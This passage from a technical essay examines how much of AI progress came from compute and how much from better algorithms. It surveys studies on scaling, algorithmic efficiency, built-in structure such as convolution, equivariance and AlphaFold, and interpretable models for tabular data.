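| Field | Improvement per tenfold increase | R² | Data points |
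|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error lower by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power. Cutting the error of a three-day temperature forecast by one degree Fahrenheit takes about 1,000 times as much computing power. Between 1972 and 2017, the American weather service's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or roughly 100 million-fold in total, and its three-day error fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees.

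The R² figures can't show what share of progress computing power caused, because methods improved over the same period. Suppose that every seven years, chess programs get ten times as much computing power, which adds 120 Elo points, and better methods, which add another 120. Because the two rise together, a regression on computing power alone would attribute all 240 points to it, with an R² near 100%. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the algorithms needed to harness it. They defend the causal reading by pointing to engineers' own experiments, such as letting a forecast run for longer to see whether it improves, and to the very large sums that organisations paid for bigger machines. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the progress came from it.

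The outside evidence for chess is mixed. When Deep Blue's builders planned their machine, they expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, not far below the regression's 242. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a later study which found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 processor, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 special chips. Better methods must therefore have contributed a great deal, more than the regression's 12% of unexplained variation would suggest.

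Some of the other results are fragile. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing power used. The oil result comes from one company, BP, because the researchers dropped three others whose data were too sparse or unreliable. It also depends on a regression that adjusts for a decline of 14 percentage points a year as the easy drilling sites ran out. That decline is larger than the yearly gain the researchers attribute to BP's computers. The weather result is the strongest, because it holds for five forecast lengths.

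### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

Researchers usually measure improvements in language model methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. This lets researchers compare better methods with better hardware, since a gain of 4 has the same effect as a computer four times as fast.

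Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated this gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their reported losses on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number that grows with the year of publication:

effective N = N × e^(g × years since a reference date)

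They treated the amount of training text the same way, with its own growth rate. A 2020 model then counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model with the same actual size and amount of training text. The fit finds the growth rates that best explain why newer models have lower losses than older ones with similar resources.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. Combining the ten best of roughly 90 versions of the formula behind this estimate gave 7.8 months, or an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. (Later writers often quote the 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole data set.) The compute used in training grew about a million-fold. A million is six powers of ten and 22,000 is about 4.3, so compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A different calculation, based on how much each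 factor lowered the models' predicted perplexity (a measure derived from loss), put compute's share at 60–95% and the share from better methods at 5–40%.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the same period, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 230-fold, while 4.5 months would give over 30 million-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. New methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. The effects of better algorithms and better training text cannot be separated at all.

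### Re-running the innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the function each unit applies to its inputs, the way the network receives the order of the words, and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training).

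Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain over the older design, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

That older design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which was standard in language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context.

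Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. They estimated that 1.9 nats of the loss was unavoidable. By that estimate, going from 5.3 to 4.4 nats cut the avoidable loss by 26%, while the transformer's advantage grew by a factor of 3.7. If both designs keep following their power laws, another 26% cut would raise the advantage to over 100-fold.

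A change whose benefit grows with compute is called scale-dependent. The researchers found one other, the switch from Kaplan's 2020 advice to Chinchilla's, which balances model size and training text more evenly. Kaplan's advice was nearly right for small models but became more wasteful as budgets grew. Extending both trends to 2023 training budgets gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a log scale |
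|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain. For a developer training with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, all the changes together might produce about a 20-fold gain.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it relies on a very long extrapolation, since Chinchilla had about 2,400 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in these experiments. Small errors in the LSTM's slope would change the 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. The finding that the gap widens is more reliable than any particular figure for 2023. In an earlier study of speech models, Droppo and Elibol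 (2021) also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

### Why "compute or algorithms" is partly a false choice

If a method's benefit depends on compute, there is no unique way to divide the credit between the method and the compute. Suppose an old and a new method both have an avoidable loss of 1.00 with a small amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces the old method's avoidable loss by 11% and the new one's by 21%.

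| Avoidable loss | Small budget | 10,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| New method | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Moving from the old method on the small budget to the new method on the large one lowers the loss by 0.60. If researchers switch methods first, the loss doesn't fall until they add compute, so compute seems to deserve all the credit. If they add compute first, it lowers the loss by 0.37, and the new method then lowers it by another 0.23, nearly 40% of the total. Ho's calculation averaged over the possible orders, which here would give the new method about 20% of the credit. That convention is reasonable, but the 20% isn't a contribution the method would have made without the compute.

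The compute-equivalent gain has the same problem. In this example it is 1 on the small budget and 100 on the large one, where the new method can reach 0.63 with a hundredth of the compute. As budgets grew, measured efficiency would improve year after year, even though nobody had invented anything since the switch. Steven Byrnes made this objection to the eight-month halving time in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to perhaps a tenfold gain.

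Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. These models become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but show no progress against ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays at about twofold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which would keep this distortion small in their internal figures. It is a bigger problem for historical studies that reach back to 2012.

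Some methods matter mainly because they make a larger training run possible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with each combination. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better text gave a 12-fold gain, while better models gave only a 3.7-fold gain. But they warn that this doesn't make work on models unimportant. As networks grow, the numbers inside them can explode or vanish during training, and chips can run out of memory. Much of the research on model design removed obstacles like these, and the benefit hardly shows up in a comparison at a small, fixed budget.

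Researchers also need compute to find better methods, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Ten times as much experimental compute would then make progress 2.8 times as fast with no additional researchers. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that progress depends on experimental compute. Most university groups could not have run an experiment as large as Chinchilla's, which took over 400 training runs.

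### The evidence since 2025

In recent estimates, methods account for more of the progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and other colleagues in December 2025, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, roughly twice the rate in the 2024 paper. It compares models by their benchmark scores, which can reflect improvements that a language model's loss does not.

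Data that AI companies used to keep secret show how large those improvements have been. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of losses since GPT-3.5 from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

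The flat stretch is more surprising, because GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, yet scored about the same. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came after pretraining. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during this period, which affects the loss per token, and the held-out sample is small.

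Comparisons of individual models don't depend on the overall shape of the curve. Anthropic published its own losses in December 2026, in a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of the reply's figures, including scores for OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
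|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. Scores for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140, though their losses were nearly equal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores on a broader index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

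Some of this progress also depended on compute. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of it, and reasoning models use much more of it for every answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the company's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

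A rough calculation supports Kaplan. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, so a model at Anthropic's ceiling used at most 170 times as much. Over four years, a sixfold annual gain from better methods compounds to about 1,300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for at least 58% of the combined growth, compared with 42% in Ho's figures for 2014 to 2023. But the sixfold rate may include gains from old innovations that became more valuable as compute budgets grew. Outsiders also cannot properly calculate the split between methods and compute, because AI companies usually keep the compute used for each model secret. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

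### What the successful methods had in common

If better methods supplied about half of the progress, scale alone did not beat design. Sutton's essay makes the narrower claim that general methods that exploit computation work best. The list of innovations is one way to check that claim.

| Change | Estimated gain | Knowledge of language built in | Easier to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 7.9-fold to 352-fold, depending on scale | Less than before | No |
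| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | None | No |
| Mixture of experts | About 2-fold | None | No |
| Optimisers and normalisation | Under 2-fold each | None | No |
| Better ways to represent word order | Small | A little | No |
| Better training text | Up to 3-fold in loss studies, 12-fold on benchmarks | Judgements about which text is useful | No |

Most of the list fits Sutton's claim. The largest gain came from a design that drops the LSTM's assumption that a reader must compress everything it has read so far into a small memory. None of the changes builds in rules of grammar or facts about the world. Reinforcement learning also fits because it is a general way to turn computation into skill, although people must still choose the tasks and define success. Pachocki describes the source of modern AI's intelligence as a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than the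 specialised techniques people might imagine.

Training text is a difficult case. GPT-2's text in 2019 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so it relied on human judgement about what was worth reading. Patel and Han describe how, by 2025, developers were training a separate model to predict which pages would improve performance. Human choices still matter, but part of the selection is now learned. The 12-fold gain may also shrink at larger scales, because a large network has the capacity to learn from mediocre text that would leave a small one with less capacity for better material.

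The identical answers in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear, because neither study included a readable language model. Ho's data set contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, largely recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and Gundlach's experiments compare black-box models with each other. The studies show that developers made progress without making models more readable, but they do not show that a readable design would have gained less from the same compute and effort.

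Thompson's data include white-box systems. The weather service's forecasts came from physics-based models, and they improved with computing power for 45 years. The chess data end in 2019, a year before Stockfish added its neural network. White-box models can therefore gain from compute when their designers find a way to use it, such as a finer grid or a deeper search. In both fields, a learned model later did even better by replacing the part that people had written.

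## Experiments on built-in structure

Estimates of algorithmic progress compare designs that differ in many ways at once. To better isolate the effect of hand-built structure, researchers train two networks on the same task, one with an assumption about the problem built into its design and one without. They then repeat the comparison with more data or more compute. Most of these experiments use images or three-dimensional shapes, where the assumptions are easy to state.

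### Convolution and the vision transformer

Convolution's assumptions about neighbouring pixels and repeated patterns let a network learn more from each picture. A 3-by-3 filter sliding over a 224-by-224 image visits 49,284 positions, and all of them help train the same nine weights. If the training pictures show cats only on the left, a filter that detects ears will still respond to a cat's ears on the right. But each filter combines only nearby pixels, so the network needs many layers to relate distant parts of a picture.

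*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested the vision transformer, which has much less of this structure. It cuts the picture into 196 square patches, turns each into a list of numbers and feeds the lists to an ordinary transformer, as if the patches were words. Every patch can draw on every other from the first layer. Each position has its own code, but the codes initially contain no information about the layout, so the model has to learn during training which patches are neighbours.

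The team trained vision transformers on three labelled image collections of different sizes, then trained each one further on ImageNet and tested it there. Only each network's first guess counted, which made the test harder than the 2012 contest, where networks had five guesses.

| Images in the first stage | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
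| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (JFT, a private Google collection) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With 1.3 million training images, the vision transformers scored a few points below ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, but they overtook the ResNets with the larger collections. A further experiment checked that the amount of data was responsible by training a vision transformer and a ResNet that needed similar amounts of computation on random subsets of JFT. The ResNet did much better with 9 million images, but the vision transformer did better with 90 million.

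On the full JFT collection, the vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. One scored 87.1% after 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, while a ResNet needed 3.3 × 10²¹ to score 87.2%. The team also tried hybrids, which process the picture with convolutions before passing it to a transformer. At around 10²⁰ FLOPs, a hybrid scored 84.9%, and a pure vision transformer needed twice as much compute to score 84.2%. At about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, both types scored 87.1%, so the convolutions no longer gave an advantage.

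The trained networks had learned some of the missing structure. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position codes, and the codes reflected the rows and columns of the picture. Some parts of the early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while others drew on most of the picture. Building rows and columns into the codes in advance brought no benefit. In a quick test, the network scored 64.0% with two-dimensional codes, 64.2% with codes that treated the patches as a simple sequence, and 61.4% with no position codes.

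### Better convolutional networks

The ResNet was already several years old in 2020. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pointed out that many studies had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, and that the strongest vision transformers had also used far more compute. They trained NFNet, a newer convolutional design, on about 4 billion labelled images and then on ImageNet.

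| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Hours of training on one chip core |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Vision transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Vision transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

A change to the final training stage raised NFNet's score to 90.4%. The comparison is inexact because the vision transformer scores come from earlier papers that used a 3-billion-image version of the collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated those training times themselves. NFNet is also better suited to the chip they used than to others. Still, the vision transformers show no clear advantage at equal compute.

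Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that its convolutional networks matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size, even after training on a large collection of images. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with a transformer's attention and reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet, beating ViT-G/14 with about two thirds of the computation.

Smith's team interprets its result as support for Sutton's view, because data and compute mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is fair, but the result also counts against the idea that built-in structure must eventually limit a network's performance, since convolution was not a handicap at this scale, even though it was unnecessary. At least part of the vision transformer's lead in 2020 seems to have come from comparing it with an older design.

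### Equivariance

A network is equivariant if changing its input in a certain way changes its output in the corresponding way. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so if a cat in an image moves ten pixels to the right, a filter's responses to it move the same distance. Many physical problems are equivariant to rotation.

Suppose a puck slides east across smooth ice at 3 metres per second. After one second it is 3 metres further east. If someone turns the whole scene a quarter turn to the left, the puck slides north and ends up 3 metres further north. A simple model could predict the distances moved east and north, x and y, from the speeds east and north, u and v:

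x = au + bv

y = cu + dv

Training on the eastward puck gives 3 = 3a and 0 = 3c, so a = 1 and c = 0, but b and d remain undetermined. A model with b = 0 and d = 0.5 fits this example perfectly but predicts that the northward puck will move only 1.5 metres. Requiring equivariance to every rotation forces d = a and b = −c, so the single example determines all four numbers correctly.

The designer could instead add a rotated copy of the example to the training data. The northward puck then gives b = 0 and d = 1, without any restriction on the model. This technique, called data augmentation, supplies the same human knowledge through the data rather than the design. A large network trained this way may learn the symmetry only approximately. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that a network's size, data or training method can matter more than its architecture for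 how well it learns symmetries. But all types of network followed the symmetries less closely on new images than on training images, and even networks designed to be equivariant broke them to some extent.

#### Whether the advantage lasts

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. The task was to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. A simulator produced 400,000 scenes with three to ten objects each, and the networks had to work out an object's next position from its previous two. The team varied training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and fitted these curves to the best loss at each budget C:

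ordinary transformer: loss = 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14/C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the loss of the ordinary transformer throughout this range. This is a large advantage, because the ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times as much compute to halve its own loss. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the results are equally consistent with a shrinking advantage and a constant one. Taken literally, the curves imply that the ratio between the losses shrank from 2.3 to 1.8 and that the ordinary transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is 100 million times the largest budget tested.

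In another experiment, the team fixed the compute and varied the amount of data. The equivariant network's lead grew as data became scarcer, but augmenting the training scenes with random rotations eliminated this lead when each scene was repeated thousands of times. When there was enough data for each scene to appear only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Augmentation could therefore match the equivariant network's data efficiency but not its compute efficiency.

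The advantage may be smaller in practice. Two networks with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. This could cancel most of a 13-fold saving unless programmers improve the software. Brehmer and colleagues also did not test a network free of hand-built structure. Both networks, for example, moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved results substantially in early tests.

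### Molecules and proteins

A molecule can twist around some of its bonds, so it can settle into several three-dimensional shapes, called conformers. Torsional Diffusion, the leading method for predicting conformers in 2022, gets a molecule's local structure from a rule-based chemistry program and uses a neural network only to predict the twists. *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023) dropped both these rules and rotational equivariance. Its network, MCF, uses diffusion, which starts with random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step.

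On a collection of 304,000 drug-like molecules, Torsional Diffusion came close to 72.7% of the known shapes. MCF reached 79.4% with 13 million parameters and 84.7% with 242 million. The team then tested 102 molecules of over 100 atoms, although those in the training collection averaged 44. Torsional Diffusion could not predict 25 of them because the chemistry program it relies on failed. On the other 77, Torsional Diffusion, with its built-in chemistry, had an average error of 1.93 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which was better than the smallest MCF's 2.02 but worse than the largest's 1.64.

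Two points weaken this result. The team compared three sizes of MCF with only one version of Torsional Diffusion, so the comparison did not show how a structured model would scale. The team also found that the molecules in one data set seem to share an orientation, probably because of the simulations that produced them. Accuracy fell when the researchers gave each training molecule its own random rotation, so the original MCF had evidently benefited from the shared orientation. A larger network recovered most of the lost accuracy.

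#### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes so well that its median error in a 2020 blind test, CASP14, was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network with a lot of biology and geometry in its design:

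- It processes the sequences of related proteins, because evolution leaves clues about which amino acids touch.
- It keeps a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids and updates each pair using third amino acids. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart.
- It gives each amino acid a position and an orientation, and moves them with equivariant operations.
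- Late in training, a penalty discourages chemically impossible bonds.

AlphaFold 3 removed much of this built-in structure (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). It predicts raw atom positions by diffusion, without equivariant operations, amino acid orientations or penalties for impossible bonds, and it does less processing of related sequences. But it keeps the table of pairs and updates it in much the same way, and it is still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

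AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on proteins and could also handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules. This wider range was a major reason for the change, since a design based on amino acids does not fit a drug molecule. The hand-built structure in AlphaFold 2 clearly limited what the model could do. The evidence that it also limited accuracy is weaker, because the developers changed many parts at once. They did report, however, that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's final stage had only a modest effect on accuracy.

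Dropping the structure also caused new errors. Some molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark, even though its developers penalised such errors when choosing between its predictions. It also tended to predict neat shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, the developers trained it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which usually predicted loose loops for those parts, so some of the old design's behaviour returned through the training data.

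#### SimpleFold

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed the table of pairs, the triangle updates and the search for related sequences. It used ordinary transformer layers with up to 3 billion parameters, and a separate language model of protein sequences to represent the input. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the predicted shape matches the real one.

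| Model | Searches for related sequences | Triangle updates | CASP14 | CAMEO22 (easier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.720 | 0.837 |

The fairest comparison is with ESMFold, which also relies on a protein language model. SimpleFold did slightly better on the harder test and slightly worse on the easier one, so the triangle updates don't seem essential. Both models fall well short of AlphaFold 2 on CASP14. AlphaFold 2's use of related sequences may explain much of that gap, but those sequences are as much extra information about the protein as a design assumption. With the same training data, SimpleFold's score rose from 0.611 at 100 million parameters to 0.712 at 1.6 billion.

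Only about 160,000 of SimpleFold's training structures came from laboratory experiments, and nearly 9 million were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Those two models had built-in structure. They learned from scarce laboratory data and then produced enough examples to train a model without that built-in structure. SimpleFold shows that a plain transformer can represent what they learned, but not that it could have learned the same from the laboratory data alone.

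### Forces between atoms

The best evidence for keeping a symmetry comes from models that replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations by predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. They fitted a power law in which the loss is proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is compute.

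| Network | Geometry built in | γ | Cut in loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 60% |

The equivariant network's advantage was roughly constant in Brehmer's experiment, but it grew with scale in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's. The more structured networks also gained more from data. When data were the limiting factor, halving the loss took about nine times as many examples for the unconstrained network and two and a half times as many for eSEN. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of FLOPs, so slow equivariant software did not change the ranking, at least for these models.

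Augmenting the data with random rotations did not close the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN. The two researchers trained some networks for 100 passes over 1% of the data. The unconstrained network began to memorise its examples, and random rotations restored its earlier rate of improvement, but eSEN's lead kept growing. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry left γ unchanged and made training take six times as much compute.

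Symmetry alone probably does not explain eSEN's advantage. Going from the unconstrained network to EGNN adds rotational symmetry but raises γ only from 0.142 to 0.173. Most of the improvement occurs between networks that all have this symmetry but differ in how much geometric detail they represent. Using more detailed directional patterns within eSEN also raised γ. Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory predicts only a small effect from symmetry, because ignoring a molecule's overall rotation removes just three of the 60 numbers needed to give the positions of 20 atoms.

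These were university-scale experiments, and the largest networks had to fit in the memory of one graphics chip. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not get an ordinary transformer to train stably on the task, and they did not test the pretraining method used for Orb, a successful force model without equivariance. They acknowledge that several other unconstrained force models perform well. Researchers are still pursuing both approaches. *How simple can you go?* (2025) applies an off-the-shelf transformer to molecular dynamics, and *BranchIP* (2026) develops equivariant models that adapt their computation.

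Some developers also use built-in structure for only part of the training. A network that calculates forces from its predicted energy conserves energy, but predicting forces directly is much easier to scale. Developers can first train the network to predict forces directly, then build in energy conservation during a shorter final stage.

### Structure as a substitute for data

As with the puck, a correct assumption rules out wrong answers that the training examples would otherwise have to rule out, so it acts like extra data and helps most when data are scarce. Convolution had an advantage with 9 million images that was gone with 90 million, and the gap between Brehmer's two networks was widest on small data sets.

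The benefit of a built-in assumption should be more likely to last if the assumption is exactly true. In the earlier worked example, the flexible model overtook the limited one because the limited one had an approximation error. An exact symmetry causes no such error, so a flexible network won't necessarily overtake an equivariant one just by training on more data. The assumption that nearby pixels belong together is only roughly true of pictures, so it is more likely to eventually hurt performance.

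The experiments fit this only loosely. Modern convolutional networks still matched vision transformers after training on billions of images, perhaps because many layers of small filters can relate distant parts of a picture. AlphaFold 3 dropped an exact symmetry and improved anyway. Models can easily learn rotation from augmented data, while equivariant operations complicate the design and can slow training, so even a true assumption may not be worth building in. Force models seem to be an exception because the structured networks also describe geometry better, and because simulations apply the models' predictions thousands of times in a row, which makes small errors matter more.

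Nearly all the networks in these experiments are opaque, including the structured ones. An equivariant network guarantees that its predicted forces will rotate with the molecule, but a chemist still cannot follow how it calculated them. The experiments show what designers gain or lose by leaving out assumptions, but not how much performance is lost by making a model readable, since that would require a readable model in the comparison.

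## Interpretable models on tabular data

Readable models have their best chance on tabular data, because the features usually have names and meanings before training begins. Researchers have also compared readable and opaque models on the same tables many times, but have rarely done so with images or text. The readable methods in recent comparisons are considerably better than the 1984 decision-tree program that Breiman tested against random forests.

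### Scores, trees and curves

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and knows two things about each borrower.

| Missed a payment last year | Credit history | Borrowers | Defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Long | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| No | Short | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Yes | Long | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Yes | Short | 200 | 120 | 60% |

A sparse score gives whole-number points to a few features, as the sleep apnea score does. Rudin describes the program's task as finding the model that minimises

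share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the amount of training error the designer would accept to make the model one term smaller. Take λ = 0.01. Predicting that nobody defaults is wrong for 200 borrowers and needs no terms, so its total is 0.20. A score that gives one point for a missed payment and one for a short history, and predicts default at two points, is wrong for 160 borrowers. Its total is 0.16 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.18, so the program chooses it. With λ = 0.03 the total would be 0.22, and the program would prefer the empty model.

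With ten features and whole-number points from −10 to 10 for each, there are about 17 trillion possible scoring systems. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model is quick but tends to reduce accuracy. Specialised programs can find the best scoring system, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of features.

An optimal decision tree minimises the same total, with size measured by the number of leaves (the groups at the ends of the branches). For these loans, the best tree splits first on missed payments and then, for borrowers who missed one, on credit history. It has three leaves and a total of 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19, while a single leaf that always predicts repayment totals 0.21. Splitting on missed payments alone doesn't reduce the number of errors, because only 40% of the borrowers who missed a payment defaulted. An optimal-tree program still finds this tree because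 it compares whole trees, using bounds to avoid checking them all. Once it has found a tree with a total of 0.19, it can discard every tree with 19 or more leaves, because the size penalty alone is at least 0.19.

A GAM for a yes-or-no outcome adds up each feature's effect on the logarithm of the odds. The best-fitting GAM for these loans predicts default rates of 3%, 13%, 23% and 57% for the four groups. These predictions are slightly wrong because a missed payment and a short history are worse together than their separate effects imply, which statisticians call an interaction. Adding a term for the pair would make the fit exact, and a person could still read that term as a small table. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* notes that GAMs become harder to read when there are several possible outcomes. If each of ten features had a separate curve for each of five outcomes, there would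 be 50 curves.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM built from thousands of tiny trees. Each tree uses one feature, and training cycles through the features, correcting a little of the remaining error each time. Suppose one tree adds 0.2 to the log odds for debts over £10,000 and another adds 0.1 for debts over £20,000. Together they add 0.2 for debts between £10,000 and £20,000 and 0.3 for larger debts. All the trees that use debt add up to a single curve, so the model remains readable however many there are. EBMs can also include a limited number of terms that each combine two features.

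Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of assuming a sum. Here is a table with a numerical outcome.

| Loan | Yearly interest rate | First month's interest |
|---|---|---|
| £2,400 | 5% | £10 |
| £2,400 | 10% | £20 |
| £12,000 | 5% | £50 |
| £12,000 | 10% | £100 |

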